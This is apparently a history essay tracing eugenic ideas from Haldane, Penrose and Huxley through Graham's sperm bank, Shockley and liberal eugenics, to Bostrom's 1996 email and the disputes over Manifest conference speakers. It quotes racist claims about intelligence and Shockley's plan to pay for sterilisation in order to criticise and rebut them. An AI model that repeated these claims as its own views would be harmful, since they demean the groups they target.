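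Haldane's own words mostly support Paul. In a 1924 essay, which Aylward and colleagues quote, he praised the Eugenics Education Society for persuading some intelligent people to have more children. He then attacked its members for opposing help for poor children, calling it "a curious policy" to fight the effects of inequality by preserving it. In another essay from the 1920s, he wrote that science justified many American eugenic measures about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. He was condemning those measures but not necessarily eugenics, since a person can reject the Inquisition and still believe the gospels.

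Germany had been sterilising people for four years when Haldane wrote, in the preface to *Heredity and Politics* (1938), that existing knowledge did not justify it. But he also said that more knowledge might justify applying to people some of the measures that had improved domestic animals, and added, "I hope that it will do so". One of his worries was that acting too early would "discredit the branch of science in which I am working".

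In the same book, Haldane quoted Harry Laughlin's model sterilisation law, which listed blind people, deaf people, orphans and tramps among the "socially inadequate". Haldane remarked that the law "goes rather far" and would interfere with liberty more than moderate socialism would. He asked who the unfit were, whether they passed on their unfitness, and who would decide. But he allowed that such a law might be necessary in the interests of the race, and promised to examine the question.

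One of Haldane's arguments against his opponents' version of eugenics also threatened his own. He had learned at Oxford that a person's traits always depend on genes and surroundings together, and that a change of surroundings can reverse how people rank. Suppose that children with one set of genes score 60 in a bad school and 70 in a good one, while children with another set score 50 and 80. Someone who tested them only in bad schools would choose the first group as parents, even though the second group's genes would produce higher scores once the country built good schools. Equal opportunities would not completely solve this problem, because the ranking would still depend on which kind of school everyone attended. Haldane taught this for years but kept his hopes for eugenics, which fits Paul's account of him but suggests that he had better reasons for doubt than he acted on.

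Haldane was also cautious about using his position. In 1934, when he was president of the Genetical Society, a rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson asked the Society to correct a Nazi official who had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood". Haldane agreed with Richardson in private but feared that a protest would split the Society. The members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment publicly on questions of heredity. They kept to the separation between pure science and politics that William Bateson had wanted, and so they said nothing when the Nazis made false claims about heredity.

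Other left-wing writers used similar language. In *Genetics and the Social Order*, published in a Marxist magazine, A. B. (1936) wrote that genetics could refute "reactionary race and false eugenic theories", which leaves open the possibility that some eugenic theories were true. Paul's argument applies less well to two of Haldane's allies.

### Hogben and Penrose

Lancelot Hogben, a Quaker and pacifist, became professor of social biology at the London School of Economics in 1930. He found in the British eugenics movement "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice, anti-feminism, snobbery, and obstruction to educational progress". In *Genetic Principles in Medicine and Social Science* (1931) he also attacked its science, including Ronald Fisher's. He argued that researchers had to diagnose people properly before they could trace a condition through families. The Spectator's 1932 review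 *Human Genetics* explained that some people had the condition called feeble-mindedness from conception, others perhaps because of something that happened in the womb, and others because of how they had lived as small children.

Hogben took this attack further than Haldane did, but he signed Muller's statement in 1939. He had done as much as anyone to show how little eugenicists knew, yet he evidently could accept genetic improvement as a distant aim for an equal society. Paul's argument therefore still applies to part of Hogben's position.

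Lionel Penrose came to genetics by an unusual route. He grew up a Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, studied psychology and philosophy at Cambridge, and went to Vienna to learn from Sigmund Freud. He then trained as a doctor because he thought anyone who studied mental disorders should. Fisher and Karl Pearson had come to human heredity through mathematics, and Haldane had worked on physiology and biochemistry. None of them had Penrose's clinical experience with people who had intellectual disabilities.

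In 1931 Penrose took a research post at a Colchester institution for people classed as "mentally deficient". Over the next seven years he examined 1,280 residents and studied their families. Before he published the results, MPs were already arguing over his earlier figures on heredity and environment. The Colchester survey, published in 1938, showed that "mental deficiency" was a collection of conditions, some with genetic causes, some with environmental causes and many with both. The American fieldworkers had also visited families, but they had looked for a pattern in a single trait, whereas Penrose began by working out what was wrong with each patient.

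Phenylketonuria shows why this mattered. People with this condition inherit two copies of a recessive gene and cannot break down a substance found in most protein, which builds up and damages the brain. It follows Mendel's rules exactly, but eliminating it through eugenics would be difficult because most people with the gene are healthy carriers. If it affects one person in 40,000, about one in 100 is a carrier, or 400 carriers for each patient. Reginald Punnett had once suggested finding the carriers of feeble-mindedness and restricting their births. Doing the same for phenylketonuria would mean interfering with hundreds of healthy people for each affected one. Penrose studied the chemistry of the condition in the 1930s, and doctors later found that, although it is inherited, a special diet from infancy could prevent most of the damage.

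Penrose also questioned the aim, arguing in a prize essay of 1934 that no group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, because a trait that is harmful in some surroundings can help in others. He thought genetics should be used to prevent and treat disease in patients, not to produce an elite. But he still trusted trained doctors, rather than statisticians like Fisher, to judge how far heredity caused a disease, although many doctors had supported sterilisation.

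People who worked with Penrose remembered that he played with patients who had Down syndrome and treated them as friends. He thought they had "a secret source of joy". Aylward and colleagues contrast this with eugenicists' large surveys, in which people became data points. Knowing disabled people may well have helped make Penrose an opponent of eugenics, but Albert Priddy and John Bell saw disabled people every day in Virginia and sterilised them, and Hogben opposed much of eugenics without running a clinic. Priddy was looking for patients to sterilise and then discharge, while Penrose was trying to find out what had happened to his patients and whether he could help, so the two men learned different things from the same daily contact.

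In 1945 Penrose succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Haldane, who had supported the appointment, wrote in *Nature* that with Penrose in the post "the eugenic movement will become a good deal more concrete". Penrose disliked the word "eugenics" so much that he avoided the department's headed notepaper. He removed the word from the title of the department's journal in 1954 and, after years of legal difficulties over Galton's bequest, from the department's name in 1963.

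## From Julian Huxley to the transhumanist movement

While Penrose was trying to remove the word "eugenics" from his department's name, Julian Huxley was still using it in public. Huxley was the grandson of Charles Darwin's defender T. H. Huxley and the brother of the novelist Aldous. He signed the eugenicists' letter of 1927 and Muller's statement of 1939, and he was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He also gave transhumanism its name. If eugenic ideas passed to the later movement through one person, it was most likely Huxley.

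### Huxley's plans for UNESCO

In 1946 Huxley was about to become the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (Huxley, 1946), he proposed a "scientific world humanism" as the agency's outlook. Much of the pamphlet concerns education, research and the arts. He wanted mass campaigns against illiteracy, education throughout adult life, and more scientists and equipment for the regions that had the least. He thought inherited mental powers had hardly changed since people lived in caves, and that progress since then had come from tools, ideas and social organisation.

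Heredity takes up about four pages. Huxley had already said that UNESCO's constitution rejected any belief in superior or inferior races, and here he called attempts to purify a race scientifically wrong. He then divided inherited inequality into two kinds. One was variety, such as some people being musical and others athletic, which he thought eugenics should preserve. The other was difference in level. He wrote that "the existence of weaklings, fools, and moral deficients cannot but be bad", and so he thought eugenics should also raise average health and intelligence. He feared that civilisation was having the opposite effect, and that a "dead weight of genetic stupidity" and disease would hold back progress. He accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years. In the meantime, he wanted UNESCO to have the question studied and to inform the public, so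 that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

The scheme depends on someone deciding which differences are harmless variety. In the same pages, just after calling variety desirable, Huxley looked forward to psychologists identifying a physical type prone to rigid moralising, so that society could bar such men from judging other people's morals.

UNESCO did not take up eugenics. Its best-known statement on heredity, issued in 1950, attacked racial doctrines. Donohue argues in *The Bare Replacement* that this left eugenicists a way to defend their ideas. People had come to think of Nazi eugenics as race science, so later supporters of eugenics could say that their own version rested on modern genetics and had nothing to do with it.

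### A name for a new belief

In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian of ideas Dunér (2025) dates the word "transhumanism" to February 1951, when Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future. Huxley used the sketch in a lecture that year and published it as an essay in 1957.

In *Transhumanism*, Huxley compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all", evolution. He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Most of his proposals concern upbringing and surroundings. He wanted schools that brought out children's talents, towns that were not ugly, training in spiritual experience and "a more favourable social environment". The essay does not contain the word "eugenics". Huxley came closest to the subject when he wrote that the aim must be "quality of people,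 not mere quantity", but he was arguing there for limits on population growth.

Someone who read only this essay could reasonably think transhumanism was an ambitious theory of education. The rhetorician Nasser Zakariya comes close to this reading, arguing that Huxley mainly meant crossing the boundaries between nations, cultures and fields of knowledge. Dunér accepts that Huxley meant this but thinks he also meant biological change. The best evidence for this is a 1951 article in which Huxley described the idea of humanity transcending its limits and, ten pages later, wrote that eugenics might eventually provide "an overriding, long-term human motive". He did not connect the two in the 1957 essay.

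Historians disagree about what followed. In 2012 Paul Weindling, a historian of medicine, argued that British eugenics continued through the twentieth century and that Huxley linked the old kind to a new one based on molecular biology. In Weindling's account, Huxley kept eugenics looking humane after the war by associating it with human rights. Alison Bashford also sees a clear connection between Huxley's transhumanism and the later movement, and thinks the only real difference is that the movement gives more importance to the individual.

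Elise Bohan, who wrote a history of transhumanism in 2018, calls it an "error" to link Huxley's use of the word to the modern movement, and argues that he never developed the movement's core ideas. Dunér points out that Bohan relied for this on remarks by Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two of the movement's leaders. Their recollections are better evidence of what they believed they were doing than of where their ideas came from.

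### President of the Eugenics Society

Huxley was more explicit when he spoke to eugenicists. In June 1962 he gave the society's Galton Lecture, as Bateson had done when he explained his refusal to join. He told the members that the modern world suffered from a "shortage of brains" able to run it. He said couples could help by having children with deep-frozen sperm from "outstanding male donors", an idea he took partly from Muller. He replied to critics that birth control and the reform of laws on homosexuality had also met with prejudice at first.

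The society itself had become less open about its aims. In 1960, with Huxley as president, its council resolved to pursue "crypto-eugenics" vigorously, which meant working for eugenic ends by less obvious means, such as giving money to family planning organisations. So a historian who looked only for the word "eugenics" would underestimate how much of the programme survived.

By then Huxley's fellow biologists were attacking his science. Lancelot Hogben, who had signed the 1939 statement with him, said in 1958 that eugenicists overrated what genetics could do for preventive medicine. Peter Medawar said in a 1959 radio lecture, "Twenty years ago it all seemed easy." Researchers had found far more genetic variation in natural populations than they had expected, and if variety is useful in itself, breeders have no single ideal to aim at.

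Penrose's work on phenylketonuria had already raised the problem of healthy carriers, and the geneticist I. Michael Lerner took it further in 1968. He observed that everyone carries several harmful mutations, so a programme that stopped all carriers from having children would end the human species. He also doubted that eugenicists could choose which behaviour to breed for, since societies give medals to pilots and generals for destruction and killing.

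In 1965 Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the most respected geneticists in America, said that no serious scientist would advocate a programme of genetic improvement until much more was known. Like Haldane in 1938, he objected to the timing more than to the aim. Donohue found that Dobzhansky supported involuntary sterilisation and wrote an admiring preface to Frederick Osborn's defence of eugenics.

Dunér describes the consensus behind eugenics as collapsing from the mid-1940s, while Donohue argues that advances in genetics strengthened many scientists' enthusiasm because eugenics now seemed to have a proper scientific basis. They can both be right, because geneticists increasingly disagreed about which eugenic measures to take, but many still thought that some form of eugenics should eventually be practiced.

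### Muller's sperm bank, without Muller

Muller spent much of his last decade promoting his old plan under the name "germinal choice". In 1963 he discussed it with Robert Graham, a Californian who had made a fortune from shatterproof plastic spectacle lenses. They soon disagreed about donors. Muller wanted men who were cooperative and kind as well as intelligent, whereas Graham cared mainly about intelligence. Muller withdrew his support and died in 1967.

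Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in Escondido, near San Diego, in 1980. He had named it after Muller but dropped the name when Muller's widow objected. He also dropped Muller's safeguard of waiting until long after a donor's death, and used living donors.

Graham began by approaching Nobel laureates. A few gave sperm, but only the physicist William Shockley admitted it publicly. The journalist David Plotz, who investigated the bank for *The Genius Factory* (2005), found no child who had a laureate for a father. Most of the laureates were old, and Graham turned to younger scientists, businessmen and athletes. The first baby arrived in April 1982. Graham had examined the homes much less carefully than the donors, and reporters soon discovered that the baby's mother had lost custody of two older children and that both parents had been to prison for fraud.

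Plotz put the number of children at about 215 by the time the bank closed in 1999, two years after Graham's death. Americans had more than 70 million babies in those years, so Graham's donors fathered about three in a million, far too few to affect the population. Nobody has studied the children systematically. Plotz heard from only a minority of the families, and those who came forward may have been unusual. Some of the children did very well at school and others were ordinary. Doron Blake, the best known, scored extremely high on intelligence tests as a boy, but said as an adult that a high IQ had not made him good or happy.

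Even a complete survey could not have answered Graham's question. The mothers had sought out an eminent donor and were likely to put great effort into their children's education, so it would have been hard to separate the effects of the donors' genes from those of the mothers' efforts. Galton had faced the same difficulty when he studied the sons of judges.

Graham meant the bank to improve humanity, but Plotz thinks its main effect was to improve the service other sperm banks gave their customers. Doctors had usually picked the donor themselves and told the couple very little about him. Graham gave women a catalogue of donors' achievements, looks and health, and other sperm banks began to do the same.

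### Shockley

Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the invention of the transistor, and his company helped start Silicon Valley. From the mid-1960s, as a professor at Stanford, he campaigned against what he called dysgenics, the genetic decline he expected if less intelligent people had more children. He also claimed that black Americans were on average less intelligent than white Americans, mainly for genetic reasons. He had no training in genetics, and the National Academy of Sciences repeatedly rejected his requests that it sponsor research on race and intelligence.

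His best-known proposal was to pay people to be sterilised, offering $1,000 for each IQ point below 100. Someone who scored 70 would get $30,000, several years' wages for a poor family at the time. Shockley called the plan voluntary, but Pritt's objection to consent given under pressure also applies to offering that much money to someone who is poor and, in Shockley's own view, less able than others to weigh the offer.

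An Atlanta newspaper compared the plan to Nazi experiments, and Shockley sued for libel. He won in 1984, and the jury awarded him one dollar. In 1982 he had run in the Republican primary for the US Senate and received less than one per cent of the vote.

Shockley repeated the arguments of the American eugenicists of the 1920s, including the racial ones, almost unchanged. Muller, Haldane and Huxley had all rejected those arguments by 1939. Graham accepted Shockley's sperm anyway, which suggests that the people who reformed eugenics could not choose who would carry it out.

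### The Extropians

The organised transhumanist movement developed in California, mostly among people interested in computers, space travel and living longer. In *Man into Superman* (1972), Robert Ettinger, who had popularised freezing dead bodies for later revival, imagined improving people until they became "transhuman". The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who changed his name to FM-2030, taught similar ideas in New York and published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989.

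Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, turned these ideas into a doctrine. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1992 they set up the Extropy Institute. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists their principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order meant order that arises from free choices without a planner, and the early Extropians were strongly libertarian. The institute ran conferences and the email list to which Bostrom sent the 1996 message he later apologised for.

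In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a more academically respectable movement that was open to people of any politics. The association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005. Pearce hoped technology would abolish suffering in animals as well as people, an aim with little precedent in eugenics.

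These organisations explicitly rejected state eugenics. The association's list of frequently asked questions says that the history of the twentieth century has left transhumanists "deeply suspicious of collectively orchestrated change". *Extropy* advertised a recorded lecture in which More asked how humanity could change its nature without central control or social engineering. The Extropians took the opposite view from Sidney Webb, who had wanted eugenicists to interfere.

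FM-2030 sometimes argued that humanity should decide jointly which genetic improvements to pursue, rather than leave the choice to individuals as others in the movement did. Dunér also observes that transhumanists often spoke of taking control of "our" evolution without making clear whom they meant.

### Liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar named the individualist position in his 1998 article "Liberal Eugenics". Parents already try to improve their children's prospects by changing their surroundings, through diet, schooling and music lessons. Agar argued that parents should generally have the same freedom to do this by choosing genes. He thought the state should tell them what is possible but not promote one ideal of a good human being.

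Bostrom quotes Peter Singer's related principle that if inflicting a condition on a newborn would be child abuse, parents should at least be allowed to prevent that condition before birth. The principle is persuasive for blindness or severe pain. It gives much less support to enhancement, because parents who let a child have average intelligence are not abusing the child.

Julian Savulescu goes further and thinks that prospective parents have a duty to select the child with the best prospects. If a couple must choose between two embryos that differ only in that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma, he thinks they ought to choose the one without it, and that other people may try to persuade them to. Muller's 1939 statement had likewise relied on moral pressure instead of compulsion.

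The strongest case for liberal eugenics is that it removes the coercion that made the old laws so cruel. Virginia could not have sterilized Carrie Buck if the decision had been hers. But free choices can still add up to a result that nobody chose. In some Asian countries, many couples have used prenatal scans to avoid having daughters, and these countries now have millions fewer women as a result. Parents can also cancel out each other's efforts. A tall child may have an advantage over shorter classmates, but no child would gain that advantage if every couple chose taller children.

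Agar's supporters can reasonably answer that a government may forbid a few harmful choices, such as selecting a child's sex, without deciding what kind of people there should be. But a liberal state would then have to watch for changes in the population and judge which are bad enough to prevent.

### What Bostrom wrote about eugenics

In his 2005 history, Bostrom acknowledges that eugenics had support on the left. He writes that progressives as well as racists worried about the gene pool, lists Sweden and Switzerland among the countries with state programmes, and gives a figure of 64,000 forced sterilisations in the United States. After the Holocaust, he writes, the goal of creating a better world "through a centrally imposed vision" became passé, and optimistic futurists put their hopes in science and technology instead.

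The next paragraph describes Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund. Bostrom quotes the passage in which Huxley introduces the word "transhumanism" but does not mention that Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom presents eugenics as a disaster from which transhumanists learned, and readers would not discover from his account that Huxley was a leading eugenicist.

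Three years earlier Bostrom had published "Existential Risks", a paper that helped define the subject. It included a short section on "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are Bostrom's). He placed these among the "crunches", in which humanity survives but never reaches its potential. He reasoned that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements were having fewer children. If this continued long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

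Bostrom gave three reasons for not worrying much. Average scores on IQ tests had risen greatly during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), though it was unclear how far this reflected real gains in ability. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose to have more intelligent and healthier children. And natural evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant first.

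A rough calculation shows how strong the last reason is. Suppose that parents, counted once for each child they have, average one IQ point below the whole population, and that children inherit half of that gap. The average would fall by half a point in a generation, or less than two points in a century. IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

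So Bostrom raised the same worry as Webb, Fisher, Huxley and Shockley, but they all wanted somebody to act on it, whereas he proposed no policy on who should have children. The passage does share one of Fisher's assumptions, that differences in achievement reflect genes closely enough for birth rates to change a nation's inherited ability. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, which runs from Plato to Bostrom, belongs to a series that presents longtermism as a return of eugenics, as part of the wider TESCREAL argument. The dysgenics section is evidence that an old eugenic fear had reached the study of existential risk, although Bostrom ranked it as a minor risk.

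### Which ideas the movement inherited

The evidence for descent is much better for some ideas than for others:

| Idea | Earlier source | Later use | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm from outstanding men | Muller, 1935 | Graham's sperm bank, 1980 | Strong: the two men discussed the plan |
| The word "transhuman" | Huxley's "transhumanism", 1951 | FM-2030 and *Extropy* | Good, though More says he coined "transhumanism" independently |
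| "Ectogenesis" | Haldane, 1923 | More's list of new words, 1991 | The same word, without credit |
| Redesigned bodies | Bernal, 1929 | Ettinger and the Extropians | Indirect: More recommended a book that acknowledged Bernal |
| Fear of genetic decline | Webb, Fisher and Huxley | Bostrom, 2002 | The same worry, by an unknown route |
| Each person's right to choose | No close eugenic source | The Extropians | Mostly a new starting point |

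Dunér traced the word through people's reading. In 1965 the science writer D. S. Halacy borrowed "transhuman" from Huxley for a book on cyborgs, which FM-2030 later used in teaching. In 1990 More recommended a book on long life that mentioned "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'", and a year later, in a list of new words, he credited Huxley with "transhuman" but himself with "transhumanism". By 1993 the definition no longer mentioned Huxley. More later wrote that Huxley's use of "transhumanism" was discovered years after the modern movement had coined the word for itself. He may honestly remember it that way, since people often pick up a word without noticing where, but the Extropians plainly knew of Huxley.

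Other similarities can be explained without a shared source. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer argued that parents would feel closer to a child whose donor they had chosen, because the child would embody their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Bostrom could have thought of this without reading Brewer, as could anyone who imagined how parents might feel about a child they had helped to design.

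The broadest idea, that humanity should take charge of its own evolution, is also the hardest to trace. Huxley repeated it for fifty years, but many other people expressed it too, and Dunér thinks the wider trends behind transhumanism would probably have taken the same course without Huxley. In 1983 Vita-More wrote in a manifesto, "We are active participants in our own evolution." Huxley could have written that sentence, but he would have meant the species, while Vita-More's manifesto addressed individuals who wanted to change themselves.

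## Nick Bostrom's email and the speakers at the Manifest conferences

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, sent a message about race and intelligence to the Extropians' email list, an unmoderated forum for discussing science fiction, technology and society. The message became public in January 2023, and his university and the effective altruists had to decide how to respond. The organisers of Manifest, a yearly conference on prediction markets in Berkeley, California, have faced a similar decision several times because critics consider some of their guests racist.

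### The email and the apology

The members of the list had been discussing offensive ways of putting things. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", and gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites." He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also wrote that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly, but that most listeners would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how it would sound to them. By his own account, he apologised within a day.

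Émile Torres, who later developed the TESCREAL argument with Timnit Gebru, found the message in the list's archives. Bostrom heard that the message was about to appear and published it himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting and the slur repulsive, and apologised without reservation. He was much less direct about the claim it made. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care sometimes leads to disparities in "skills and cognitive capacity", which he considered a moral travesty. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

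He also asked himself whether he supported eugenics, and answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He favoured giving parents wide choice in embryo screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement. This position is liberal eugenics, which he had defended in print for years.

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this was enough. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* called the apology defensive because it stressed the email's age, and said any discussion of race and intelligence should show empathy and rigour. Someone replied that the real question was whether Bostrom had to lie about how he saw ambiguous evidence. Nobody needed him to lie, but readers could reasonably want to know which part of the email he had never believed, since he had said in 1996 that he thought the sentence was true and in 2023 that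 the email did not represent his views "then or now".

### "All people count equally"

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement and its forum, responded within days. Its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* (2023) condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and called the belief that "all people count equally" the core of effective altruism.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, made the main objection. He complained that the statement linked to neither the email nor the apology and left unclear which of them it condemned. He also denied that effective altruists have a deep commitment to counting everyone equally. He said he gave people roughly equal weight because human populations do not seem to differ much in the things that matter morally, such as the capacity to suffer. If they did differ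 a lot, he argued, effective altruists would face a dilemma. He expected any variation to be small and not to match racist ideas.

Other members thought he had misread an ordinary principle. Suppose a treatment would give a young woman fifty more years of life and an old man five. A doctor who values each year equally can treat the woman first because she would gain more years, without thinking that she matters more. The Centre later said this was roughly what it had meant.

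The disagreement is about more than wording. Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equality is a moral idea about how to treat people, not a factual claim about their abilities, so no test result could disprove it. Habryka's version does depend on facts, but they are facts about happiness and suffering, and a high IQ score would not give anyone extra weight. Still, his version protects people less if others get the facts wrong, as H. G. Wells did when he applied a single standard to every race in *Anticipations*.

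The Centre apologised for its wording but not for speaking up. It explained that the paragraph referred to the 1996 email, that staff had drafted it as a quotation for journalists, and that posting it to the community had been a mistake. Some members had told the Centre they were glad it had said something.

### Oxford and the end of the institute

Oxford suspended Bostrom while the university and its philosophy faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded there in 2005. On 10 August 2023, seven months after he published the email, the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

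The institute's troubles had begun before Torres found the email. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" and said the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes the institute's final report, in which senior researcher Anders Sandberg described "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

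Ough found faults on both sides. Institute staff calculated that it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant into their account. The faculty was tired of paying for things such as a guest's phone card that the institute had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

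Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason for closing the institute was a lack of capacity to manage it, and he denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, and the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public. But the email may have made the institute harder to save. Its senior staff were trying to move it to another department or out of Oxford, and for seven months they could not speak to their director.

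### A grant to a Swedish foundation

In January 2023, the month Bostrom's email became public, the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, an online newspaper that Expo considers far-right. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had signed the offer letter. The institute replied that it had rejected the grant in November 2022, after looking into the foundation more closely, and had paid nothing. It accepted that people could reasonably ask why it had not said no earlier, and said it would improve its checks.

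The institute withdrew its offer before the story appeared, so the offer is weak evidence of sympathy with the far right. It is better evidence of careless vetting, because the institute made the offer in writing before learning of the recipient's far-right ties, which Swedish newspaper readers probably knew about.

### Who came to Manifest

A prediction market lets people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. Manifold, a company that runs such a market, and its sister charity Manifund organise Manifest. They rent Lighthaven, a group of buildings in Berkeley owned by Habryka's Lightcone.

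The argument about the conference is largely about human biodiversity (HBD), the name some proponents give to claims of inherited group differences in traits such as intelligence. Critics call it race science. Average IQ scores do differ between some groups, including black and white Americans, and genes account for part of the variation between individuals within a group. Neither fact shows that genes cause the gap between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated why in 1970. If a farmer sows seed from one sack in two plots, one with good soil and one with poor, genes may account for all the differences between plants within each plot, while the soil accounts for the whole gap between the plots.

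Richard Hanania, a political writer, has been the most controversial speaker. In August 2023 HuffPost reported that he had written for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym about ten years earlier, and he replied that he now found those beliefs repulsive. But in May 2023 he had written on Twitter that reducing crime would take more policing, imprisonment and surveillance of black people. He had also called some people "animals", which many readers took to mean black people. When a forum member asked him about this, he said he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, and that it was "an unthinking tweet in the moment".

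Critics objected to the other guests for different reasons. Jonathan Anomaly, one of the philosophers who wrote with Singer about the word "eugenics", published an article called "Defending Eugenics" in 2018. Simone and Malcolm Collins campaign for higher birth rates. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-testing company, resigned as Michigan State University's vice-president for research in 2020 after petitioners accused him of scientific racism, which he denied. Razib Khan writes about population genetics, and *The New York Times* dropped him as a contributor in 2015 after Gawker reported on his links with right-wing publications. Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger, defends published estimates of average IQ by country. Brian Chau ran a group that opposed slowing down AI.

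The philosopher David Thorstad, a former researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has kept a list of the speakers he objects to. Together with the organisers' own guest lists, it gives this record:

| Year | Disputed guests | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hanania, Anomaly, the Collinses | Anomaly spoke; after protests, Hanania signed books instead of speaking |
| 2024 | Hanania, Anomaly, the Collinses, Chau, Hsu, Khan | Hanania was a special guest; the others spoke |
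| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu, Cremieux | All three spoke |
| 2026 | Hsu, Khan, Cremieux | All three spoke |

Being on this list does not mean that a person is racist, and some of the sessions had little to do with race. Hsu published *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026*, a recording of his public conversation with Khan about ancient DNA, embryo screening, AI and university reform.

### How many of them work on AI safety

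The conference clearly overlaps with the AI safety community, but nobody has published a count of the attendees they share. The organisers expected 500 to 650 people at the 2026 conference, from fields including forecasting, rationality, effective altruism and "AI & AI safety" (*Come to Manifest 2026*, 2026). About 250 people attended the first conference (Manifest, 2024).

The guest lists give a rough idea of how much the AI safety community took part in Manifest. The special guests in 2023 included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, alongside Hanania and Anomaly. At least seven of the 57 speakers on the 2024 website were well known for their work on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace and Ajeya Cotra. The 2025 list included Soares and Miles again, along with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (Manifest, 2025).

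None of this shows what these people think about race. Holly Elmore, who ran the American branch of a campaign to pause AI development, was on the programme in 2024 to argue against Chau. Most AI safety researchers have never been to Manifest, and those who went may have gone for the forecasting, to see friends or to disagree with someone.

### The sign-ups and one attendee's account

In June 2024 *The Guardian* described several of Manifest's guests as racists or eugenicists in an article about Lightcone. An attendee replied in Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) that the sessions included a lecture on the derivative of a discontinuous function, a debate about AI and a night market for rare objects.

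A forum member tried to measure how large the disputed part of the conference was by counting advance sign-ups for sessions. On the Saturday, 57 people signed up for the Collinses, 60 for Anomaly, 76 for Khan and 86 for Gene Smith, who writes about genetic enhancement. Smith had the most sign-ups in his time slot, and the others each came second in theirs. The four sessions drew 279 sign-ups, about 4 per cent of the roughly 7,000 for the whole conference.

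That percentage understates these sessions' share of sign-ups for talks, because the 7,000 included sign-ups for dinners and parties. But the 279 sign-ups may have come from far fewer people, since anyone could sign up for several sessions. Smith and Anomaly were there to talk about choosing children's genes, which need not involve any claim about race. Another attendee offered to bet that such sessions would not rank among the ten biggest subjects of the conference. The sessions seem to have been a small but popular part of the programme.

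Conversations between sessions are harder to measure. One attendee, who spent more than a week at Lighthaven for Manifest and two related events, wrote under a pseudonym that almost everyone there was clever and extremely friendly. But the attendee also met a group who were curious about HBD and who mentioned "demographics" to strangers to see how they would react. The attendee counted eight special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, a writers' festival the weekend before, as supporters of eugenics or HBD. Many people also went to an unofficial party at the home of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who argues against democracy.

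A member of Lightcone's staff objected that the attendee called people racist without giving examples or saying whether the word meant hostility or a belief about genes. The attendee replied that examples would reveal their identity, and suggested an anonymous survey. The account is therefore one person's impression, but that person enjoyed the events and wanted to return.

### The organisers' defence

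In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Austin Chen (2024), a co-founder of Manifold, took responsibility for the invitations. He had chosen about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He listed all 57 names from the website and asked readers to judge for themselves. He said most sessions were about forecasting, finance, technology, philosophy, games and other subjects that nobody found controversial.

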